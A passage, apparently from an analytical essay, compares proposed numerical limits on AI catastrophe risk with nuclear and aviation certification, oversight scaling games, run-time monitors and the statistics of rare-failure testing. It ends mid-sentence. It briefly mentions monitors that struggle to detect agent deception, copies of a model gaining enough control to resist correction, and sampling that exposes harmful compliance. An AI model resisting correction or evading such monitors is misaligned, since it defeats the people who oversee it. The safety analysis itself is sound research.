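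Russell seems to agree that the limit should depend on the harm. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a January webinar, reports him saying that it might be acceptable for an AI system to impersonate a human once a month, but that the limit on the risk of human extinction should be perhaps one in a hundred million per year. In his statement the previous December, he had applied the same number to loss of control, which people might survive.

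Company leaders' estimates are far above any of these limits. Russell cites admissions of one in ten, one in five and one in three, which are 10 million, 20 million and 33 million times his limit. Those ratios treat the estimates as yearly risks, but he gives no period for them, and such guesses often cover decades or all of the future. If they cover 20 years, one in ten is about 0.5% a year and one in three about 2%, which are roughly 500,000 and two million times his limit. Even these yearly risks are at least 50 times the loosest reactor figure in the table, so Russell's complaint would still hold if he had quoted the regulators correctly.

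### Choosing a limit for extinction

The simplest way to set a limit for extinction is to keep the expected number of deaths constant. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, 80 million times as many as an accident that kills 100, so its limit should be 80 million times lower. Starting from the UK basic safety level gives a limit of one in 8 trillion per year, and starting from the regulatory focus level gives one in 800 trillion per year.

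Safety engineers often draw such rules as a societal risk curve. For every number of deaths N, the curve shows the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people:

$$F(N) = \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

C sets how strict the curve is overall, and the exponent a determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. An exponent above 1 reflects the view that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths, according to the NRC history. If the curve passes through the UK regulatory focus level, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 lowers the extinction limit from one in 800 trillion to about one in 30 quadrillion.

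These results depend more on the formula than on anything known about extinction. Engineers drew the curves for accidents with perhaps thousands of deaths, and experience with those accidents doesn't determine the right slope for billions. Counting deaths also leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and anyone who thinks those lives matter would want an even lower limit.

Nobody could show that a risk is as low as one in 800 trillion anyway. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on the safety of particle colliders, that the chance of a mistake in the argument can be much larger than the calculated risk. If one such calculation in 1,000 is badly wrong, a result of one in 800 trillion provides little more reassurance than one in a million. The same is true of one in a hundred million, unless independent lines of evidence support it.

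Another approach compares AI with natural dangers, as the US safety goals compare reactors with other accidents. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. Russell's limit would allow AI to add about the same risk, while the American rule of 0.1% would allow only one in 100 billion a year. The asteroid comparison is probably the best argument for Russell's number, though he doesn't seem to have made it. People can understand it, and it makes clear that choosing between doubling a natural risk and adding 0.1% to it is a value judgement. Guerra and Khlaaf note that Starr similarly saw reactor thresholds as inseparable from how the public perceives and values risks.

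### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025, Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that they will lose control of very advanced AI before they build it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

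Three in a million is 300 times Russell's yearly limit, although Compton was judging a single decision. Probably no one calculated that figure, either. In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report on the problem that compared how fast burning nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot gas would lose energy as radiation. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature they considered, so the fire would go out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that Compton's odds were a misunderstanding.

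The physicists were confident because they had a model of the process, with reaction rates they could measure or bound and a margin between gains and losses. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT, takes a step towards one. It models the supervision of a strong AI system by weaker ones as a game and rates the players much like chess players. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the most favourable of four games. Tegmark estimated the Compton constant for a race to human-level AI at over 90%. Converting game scores into a probability of losing control of the real world requires assumptions about how strong future systems will be and how closely the games resemble reality, and no evidence yet settles either question.

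Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculate the constant and agree on the result, their agreement will create the political will for international rules. Even if they disagreed, publishing the calculations would let other people find the assumption that caused the disagreement, which they can't do with bare estimates such as one in ten or one in three.

### Whether a number would mislead

Critics of numerical limits for AI can point out that the method behind the reactor figures needs records of how often parts fail and an agreed account of how the failures combine, and that loss of control has neither. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI has little historical data and that trained models have no blueprint. A fault tree for the simplified reactor has a branch for each generator, but it is unclear what the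 branches would be for a language model. Two copies of the same model would also be poor backups for each other, because they have the same faults.

Nuclear regulators have themselves declined to give numbers in a similar situation. When the NRC issued its trial safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage, saying there was no basis for measuring the risk. A saboteur looks for the weak point, so past failure rates are a poor guide to what will fail next. Russell acknowledges in Stellar Moments' summary that AI has this problem too, because malicious users, unlike earthquakes, search for vulnerabilities. An AI system that worked against its operators would be even harder to fit into a fault tree. A figure such as one in a hundred million could then imply false precision, and a company under pressure to produce it could adjust its assumptions until they gave that figure.

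Russell's complaint is that this number is missing. When companies object that they cannot comply with any limit on risk, he answers that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. Touzet and colleagues similarly want developers to model the risks and regulators to compare the results with thresholds set in advance.

If the burden of proof is on the maker, Russell is right that a missing estimate counts against the product, not the rule. But the history of nuclear power supports him less than he suggests. US regulators licensed reactors for about two decades before the 1975 study gave them a way to calculate the overall risk. They assumed severe accidents, used pessimistic figures for the consequences, and required containment buildings and other barriers to limit the harm. So a regulator can approve a dangerous machine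 without knowing the probability of disaster, if engineers understand the machine well enough to say how bad the assumed accidents could get and to contain them. An AI company following this precedent could leave out the one-in-a-hundred-million figure, but it would have to describe the worst its system could do and show that its barriers would hold.

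## How software in aircraft and reactors is certified

Aviation regulators go further than the early reactor regulators did, because they still approve flight software without any estimate of how likely it is to fail. They judge the code by how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, and don't apply the one-in-a-billion limit to it. This is called process-based certification.

### What DO-178C requires

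The main standard for flight software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed together. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to comply with the law, although the standard itself is not law.

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software malfunctioned. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet.

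| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and every input to a decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
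| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No rule |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No rule |

Level A has 71 objectives, none of which specifies a failure rate. Typical objectives are that the requirements are accurate and consistent and that the code complies with them. For 30 of the 71, someone other than the author of the work must do the checking.

Much of the work is the tracing described earlier. At levels A to C, engineers link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they follow the links in both directions.

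The coverage rule for level A, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is easiest to see in an example. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing and press the aircraft onto its wheels. They must not all rise in flight. A simplified rule is to raise them if the pilot has armed them (A) and either both main landing gears carry weight (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C):

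$$A \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C)$$

Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations. MC/DC doesn't require all eight, but the tests must show that each input can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on both gears (B) | Wheels spinning fast (C) | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | rise |
| 2 | no | yes | no | stay down |
| 3 | yes | no | no | stay down |
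| 4 | yes | no | yes | rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a gap in coverage can reveal code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer has left in a maintenance switch that raises the spoilers whatever the other inputs are. The requirements don't mention the switch, so it stays off in every test. Test 1 still runs every statement, and tests 1 and 2 produce both possible results, which satisfies the rules for levels B and C. Only MC/DC reveals that the tests never checked the switch's effect. The engineers must then either remove the switch or write a requirement for it and test the code against that requirement.

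No coverage rule can reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with a similar spoiler rule landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, one main gear first. For about nine seconds, the second gear carried too little weight and the wheels turned too slowly, so the software kept the spoilers down, as its requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

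### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

FAA guidance treats a software error as a mistake in the design. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for pumps by counting failures, because pumps wear out and identical pumps fail at different times. Code doesn't wear out, so a fault in it has been there since someone wrote it. Every copy contains the fault and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions occur. The FAA's system safety guidance has long held that it isn't feasible to assess how many errors remain after development. Under DO-178C, a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers can't use level A as a failure probability in a fault tree.

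The conceptual part of this reasoning is weaker than the practical part. Software can have a failure rate because the conditions that trigger a fault occur with some frequency. If they arise on one flight in a million, the program fails on one flight in a million. The practical difficulty is measuring that rate, because the testing needed to establish a very low one would take far too long.

### Reactor software and the British cap

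Nuclear regulators also rely heavily on process. The international standard IEC 60880 covers software for a reactor's most important safety functions. Much of it resembles avionics practice, including written requirements, simple design, and checks by people who didn't write the code. The NRC's guidance on computers in safety systems does not accept a numerical reliability goal as the only proof that a computer is reliable enough.

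Regulators worry most about faults that several computers share. A reactor may have four protection computers, any two of which can shut it down. But if all four run the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all. The NRC therefore expects designers to show that the plant could cope with such a fault, using a different kind of equipment if necessary.

Writing the program twice does not reliably protect against faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on them. Multiple versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, probably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

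Britain lets operators claim a failure probability for a computer-based safety system, but inspectors are generally unwilling to accept a claim of fewer than one failure per 10,000 demands for a single system. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The limit applies however good the engineering is, because the evidence can't support a stronger claim.

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that started up in 1995, runs roughly 100,000 lines of code. The safety case had to show that the makers had developed the software to a very high standard and that independent assessors had found it sound. The assessors analysed the code mathematically against its specification and checked that the program in the memory chips matched the source code. Even so, the station has a secondary protection system, made of hard-wired magnetic logic with no software,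 that can shut the reactor down after the more frequent kinds of fault.

Suppose a fault that requires a shutdown happens once a year. A computer system at the British cap would fail to act about once in 10,000 years. If a hard-wired backup failed on one demand in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both would fail on the same fault about once in ten million years. Most of the improvement comes from the backup being different from the computer system, and no amount of extra work on the software would get the same credit.

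### What the practice means for the argument about AI

Russell complains that AI developers offer no "quantitative guarantee", but his critics can fairly reply that the makers of flight software, including the code in autopilots, have never supplied one either. Under the British cap, no single computer system could meet his limit of a one-in-100-million yearly risk of losing control. If the system had to act once a year, the strongest claim allowed would be a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of failure, which is 10,000 times his limit. Two systems at the cap would together just meet his limit, provided they never failed for the same reason.

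Regulators have also approved bad designs on the basis of process evidence. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. As at Warsaw, the main problem was in the requirements. No one has a theory that connects DO-178C's 71 objectives to a failure rate. Regulators trust the standard largely because airliners with certified software have a very good record, and AI developers might ask for a chance to build a record of their own.

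The argument for trusting process evidence about ordinary software is that people can read the requirements and the code, and judge whether the code satisfies the requirements. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think that engineers can sometimes build extremely reliable software because it has a specification, and that this is unlikely for learned models, which have none. They also draw on "possible perfection", the idea from software reliability research that a small, carefully checked program may contain no serious faults. Its failure rate would then be zero, although nobody has measured it, and good process evidence is a reason to think this might be true.

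Nobody can reasonably expect a neural network that recognises images or holds conversations to be free of serious faults, because, as Bensalem and colleagues put it, the failures are "too easy to find". Once everyone agrees that a component will sometimes fail, a regulator has to ask how often, and records of careful development don't show this. The precedent of flight software therefore gives AI developers limited help, because it excuses them from giving a failure rate only if they can offer another reason to believe that serious faults are absent.

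Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry speaker who would avoid the problem by verifying each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether a neural network or ordinary code performs it. This would be a big change. At the higher levels, DO-178C requires engineers to examine the implementation as well as the behaviour, and the maintenance switch in the spoiler example shows why.

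### One requirement in code and in a network

A system that recommends cruising altitudes might be required never to recommend more than 37,000 feet to an aircraft weighing 70 tonnes or more. In ordinary code, a programmer can write one line that reduces any higher recommendation to 37,000 feet if the aircraft weighs at least 70 tonnes. The trace links the requirement to that line, and the line to tests just below, at and above 70 tonnes.

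Now suppose a network does the job. To keep the arithmetic short, let it have one input, the weight *w* in tonnes, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.1w - 5) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.2w - 13)$$

$$\text{altitude in thousands of feet} = 41 - 1.5h_1 - 1.2h_2$$

At 70 tonnes, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the network recommends 36,800 feet. Both values increase with weight, so heavier aircraft get lower recommendations. This two-line proof shows that the network meets the requirement. But neither 70 nor 37 appears in the network, and no single parameter implements the limit. If retraining changed the 1.2 to 0.9, the recommendation at 70 tonnes would rise to 37,100 feet and violate the requirement. That parameter affects the recommendation for every aircraft over 65 tonnes, and a reviewer comparing the old and new parameters would have no reason to suspect it.

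Engineers can still verify the requirement here by checking the whole calculation. But a reviewer can't usefully trace the second hidden unit to a particular requirement, and therefore can't tell whether the unit also does something that nobody asked for.

Both checks are harder in a larger network. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) points out that conventional models have structured intermediate results, while a network may have millions of unstructured ones. An engineer who knows a physical law the answer should obey has no obvious place in the network to check for it.

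Coverage rules also don't work for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Full coverage of a network therefore shows only that engineers ran it once, whereas full MC/DC coverage of the spoiler code shows them what each input to the decision does.

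The FAA has suggested three "Overarching Properties" that keep the purpose of these checks without prescribing the method. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes them. The intended behaviour must be right, the system must behave as intended under foreseeable conditions, and anything in the system that the intended behaviour doesn't require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. A network could in principle satisfy all three. But the properties are hard to enforce because they come without a clear checklist, and Tambon and colleagues found little sign that industry had adopted them.

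### Aviation's rules for machine learning

EASA first wrote general guidance, which sorts AI systems into those that assist people (level 1), those that cooperate with people (level 2) and those that act with little or no human intervention (level 3). The core of the guidance is "learning assurance", which extends the discipline of DO-178C to data and training. Developers must show that the training data suit the conditions the system will meet, that the test data are independent, and that the model still behaves the same way after it is transferred to the aircraft's computer.

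Besides good process, EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data the developer used. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only applications with no learned components at software levels A or B. This rule keeps neural networks out of functions whose failure could directly bring down an aircraft.

The FAA started with individual projects. Its first notable case is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Collins chose the function because it is only advisory, at level D, and submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved a document setting out how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. The approval covers a method of showing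 compliance and does not by itself certify a product.

The Collins network is also about the easiest kind for a regulator to assess. The slow algorithm still exists, so engineers can presumably use it to calculate the right answer for any input and compare the network's answer with it. Chatbots and networks that detect other aircraft in camera images have no such algorithm to be checked against.

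The two agencies hope to rely on a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. It will also cover only models that engineers train by supervised learning and then freeze, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. It would not cover a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

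The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is significant because the FAA has approved ordinary software on process evidence for decades. It supports Russell's view that opaque systems need something more, although the FAA is asking for measurements of a model's performance, which is much less demanding than asking for proof that disaster is less likely than one in a hundred million.

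Most of these rules were still drafts in 2026. The committee's slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the joint standard, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed it as a draft due on 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and level 3 systems for the first time.

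The best-known candidate for approval is PilotEye, a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that Daedalean was working with both agencies to certify PilotEye and a helicopter version at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a September conference, lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved aircraft system.

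### Machine learning in reactors

Nuclear regulators have published less. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles rather than a standard. It advises developers to consider an AI system's autonomy and the severity of its failure together. A program that controlled a reactor would therefore need much more scrutiny than one that helps staff search maintenance records.

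*Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, made by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July, to use AI throughout the life of a new kind of nuclear system, from design to decommissioning, including control of the plant. Zaremba considers the opacity of today's language models fundamentally incompatible with nuclear safety requirements. The proposal includes a platform for engineering verification, but it does not yet provide evidence that a regulator could accept.

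British assessors credit software that they can read line by line with no better than one failure per 10,000 demands, and they seem unlikely to credit a neural network that they can't read with greater reliability. An operator that wanted to use a network in a protection system would probably have to put a simpler system beside it, as Sizewell B did.

### Simple monitors over unverified networks

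Engineers can build that idea into a single machine. A complicated controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal operation. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup before anything dangerous happens. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. If the monitor and the backup are correct, the safety claim does not depend on the network.

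The runway steering network described earlier could have such a monitor. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide, so its edge is 22.5 metres from the centre line, and the aircraft's wheels are 4 metres either side of its middle. The aircraft is rolling at no more than 30 metres per second, and the backup needs two seconds to straighten it. The monitor takes over whenever the aircraft points more than 5 degrees away from the runway's direction. At that angle it drifts sideways at 30 × sin 5°, or about 2.6 metres per second, and could drift 5.2 metres before the backup has straightened it. The monitor must therefore also take over once the aircraft is

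$$22.5 - 4 - 5.2 = 13.3\ \text{metres}$$

from the centre line. Engineers could write these two checks in a few lines of code, trace them to requirements and test them to level A. They would not need to know anything about the network's parameters.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The monitor must be able to locate the aircraft without relying on the network's cameras, perhaps by using the radio beam that guides landing aircraft along the centre line. It must also be able to measure danger, and the backup must work from any position at which it might take over. Here the backup only has to straighten the aircraft and brake. A safe fallback is harder to find in the air, where the aircraft cannot stop.

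Regulators haven't settled how much credit such a design deserves. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) describes run-time assurance systems as new to small aeroplanes and tells applicants to coordinate with the agency, which is still drafting its policy. Under existing practice for aircraft systems, a level A component can sometimes share responsibility for a catastrophic hazard with an independent one at level C. A verified monitor might therefore allow the use of a network that could never reach level A. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither agency will relax its requirements for a network merely because it is part of a larger system.

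Some limits on an AI agent on a computer network are as easy to check as a distance from a centre line. A few lines of code can block payments above a certain amount or connections to unapproved addresses, however capable the agent is. There is no simple limit like the 13.3 metres for detecting deception, or help with a weapon that the agent describes in harmless-looking steps. A monitor that could recognise either would probably have to be another large trained network, which would also need to be certified.

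## How much testing can show about rare failures

A regulator who can't interpret a network can still run it many times and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation gives the lowest failure rate that the tests can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen *n* clean trials can rule out any *p* large enough to make such a run very unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5%. The highest *p* that survives is the solution of

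$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The charity whose AI agent leaked nothing in 10,000 tests can claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent leaks in at most 3 of every 10,000 conversations, provided the tests resemble real use. At 1,000 conversations a day, that still allows two leaks a week.

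Showing that a computer fails no more than once per 10,000 demands, the British nuclear cap, takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible on a simulator. To show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Russell's limit of a one-in-100-million yearly risk of losing control would require 300 million failure-free years. Any failure during testing increases these totals, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

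### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined whether cleverer testing could close this gap, and both concluded that it couldn't. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than once in a billion hours. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single unit for 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 units for 114 years.

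Engineers can try to shorten testing by extrapolating. They fix each bug as it appears and use a "reliability growth model" to project how the failure rate will fall. For one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

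Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this happens. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In the test records of a command and control system, they found that total testing time rose twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

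They also asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion.

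Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. The test only has to cover the inputs, not the time between them, so it can fit centuries of work into a short period. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to see a failure within 16 days if the system fails at the highest rate allowed. A flight control system handles ten inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. This shortcut works for some AI products but not others. A company can put millions of short questions to a chatbot in a day, but if an agent works on a project for a week, each test takes about a week.

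In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on whatever decides if each answer was right. A language model's answers are harder to check than a shutdown system's, because a person or program has to judge millions of pages of text. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had credited to them. The level of reliability that testing can support depends on the system and the budget.

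Both 1993 arguments support Russell's premise that testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. But they apply to any complex software that engineers judge by its behaviour alone, including the software in airliners, and not just to deep learning.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Zhao and colleagues propose using conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with what engineers usually know about a system before testing it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, and filling in the gaps with a convenient curve can make the result too optimistic. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000". It then uses the detailed prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic result.

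Suppose the engineer who holds that belief wants to show that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, if she is right, the true figure is exactly one in 100,000. If she is wrong, it is just above one in 10,000, which is bad enough to miss the requirement but good enough to pass many tests. Write θ for her initial confidence, ε for the failure probability she believes in and *p* for the one she has to demonstrate. After *n* clean trials, her confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

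$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With her numbers, this reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean trials, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three.

That saving is useful but far too small to meet Russell's limit. Someone already 90% sure that the yearly risk of losing control was below one in a billion would still need 83 million years without a loss of control to become 95% sure that it was below one in a hundred million. Almost all of the final confidence would come from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that engineers who test for 1,000 hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

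A good development process could in principle justify a strong initial belief, but a short record of success provides little support for one. If a method has produced an adequate system in all *n* attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that observer should still expect a one-in-twelve chance of failure. No one has even ten AI systems that are known to meet a limit like Russell's.

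For language models, the available evidence weighs against a strong initial belief in near-perfection. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these results don't measure error rates in everyday use. They still fit the view of Bensalem and colleagues that failures of learned systems are too easy to find for anyone to assume near-perfection. The exam also shows that a good average can hide unreliability on tasks a model is able to do.

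Published forms of conservative Bayesian inference also assume that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

### Many copies with the same faults

A company can run a million copies of a model at once, which could cut 300 million years of testing to as little as 300 if each copy meets different inputs and the fault depends on those inputs. Extra copies don't help with a fault that depends on something all the copies have in common.

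Testing many copies of a program may reveal nothing about a fault that the same event triggers in all of them. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would misread 2000 as 1900. Ten thousand computers running such a program throughout 1998 would have built up 10,000 machine-years without a date failure, then all failed at the start of 2000. For that fault, the whole year of testing counted as one trial, because every computer had the same date. A language model might have a similar fault that is triggered by a major news event, a jailbreak that spreads online within hours, or the first time its copies control enough of a company's systems to resist correction.

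Shared faults also make it risky to have copies check one another. Butler and Finelli calculated the risk for three versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be as high as one in 100. Testing can't easily show whether the failures are independent. Suppose two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

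Buying the models from different companies would help, though perhaps not much. The 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written independently but still tended to fail on the same inputs, and rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

The risk of losing control of AI systems is even harder to estimate by counting failures. Each trial is a year of the whole world with these systems in it, so a year provides only one trial, however many copies are running. The trials also differ from one another, because next year's models will be more capable, and a year without loss of control under weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. If the loss of control were permanent, there would be at most one failure to count, and it would come too late for the count to help prevent it.

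Researchers can count lesser incidents, such as agents that break into computers they were not supposed to access, but they have no agreed model for turning that count into a probability of losing control.

### Self-driving cars

Testing has a much better chance with self-driving cars, because they are compared with human drivers, who kill people fairly often. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated the required distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars driving day and night would need twelve and a half years.

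That target is far easier to meet than aviation's, though it seemed discouraging in 2016. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause one death in about 3.7 million hours, so the rate a car maker has to demonstrate is about 270 times aviation's one in a billion hours. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement. A much safer fleet could do so sooner, and counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths, would also give an earlier answer.

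Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has published the largest record of driving without a person at the wheel. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. By the end of September 2025, the total was 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at about 90%. The comparison depends on how the company estimates the human crash rate, but errors in that estimate are unlikely to account for a difference this large.

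The record up to that date doesn't establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. They had been involved in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. If neither crash counts as a failure of Waymo's system, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. If both count, the bound is about 5, and the fleet would need about 580 million miles, with no further deaths, to match Kalra and Paddock's figure. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, unless the cars have a rare type of fatal failure that doesn't first show up in the injury data.

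Waymo also changed its software as the miles accumulated, so strictly speaking the record covers a series of systems and not the current one. Regulators and the public have tolerated this because each crash harms a few people at most, and the company could start with a small fleet and expand as the evidence came in. A developer can't collect evidence about a global catastrophe this way.

### Estimating failures before they happen

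Language models have one advantage over cars in testing, because an engineer can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five small models. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A safety test that takes one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these failures.

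Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and corrected for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the real model gives it one time in 10,000. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts for only a thousandth, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce it, and the estimate is

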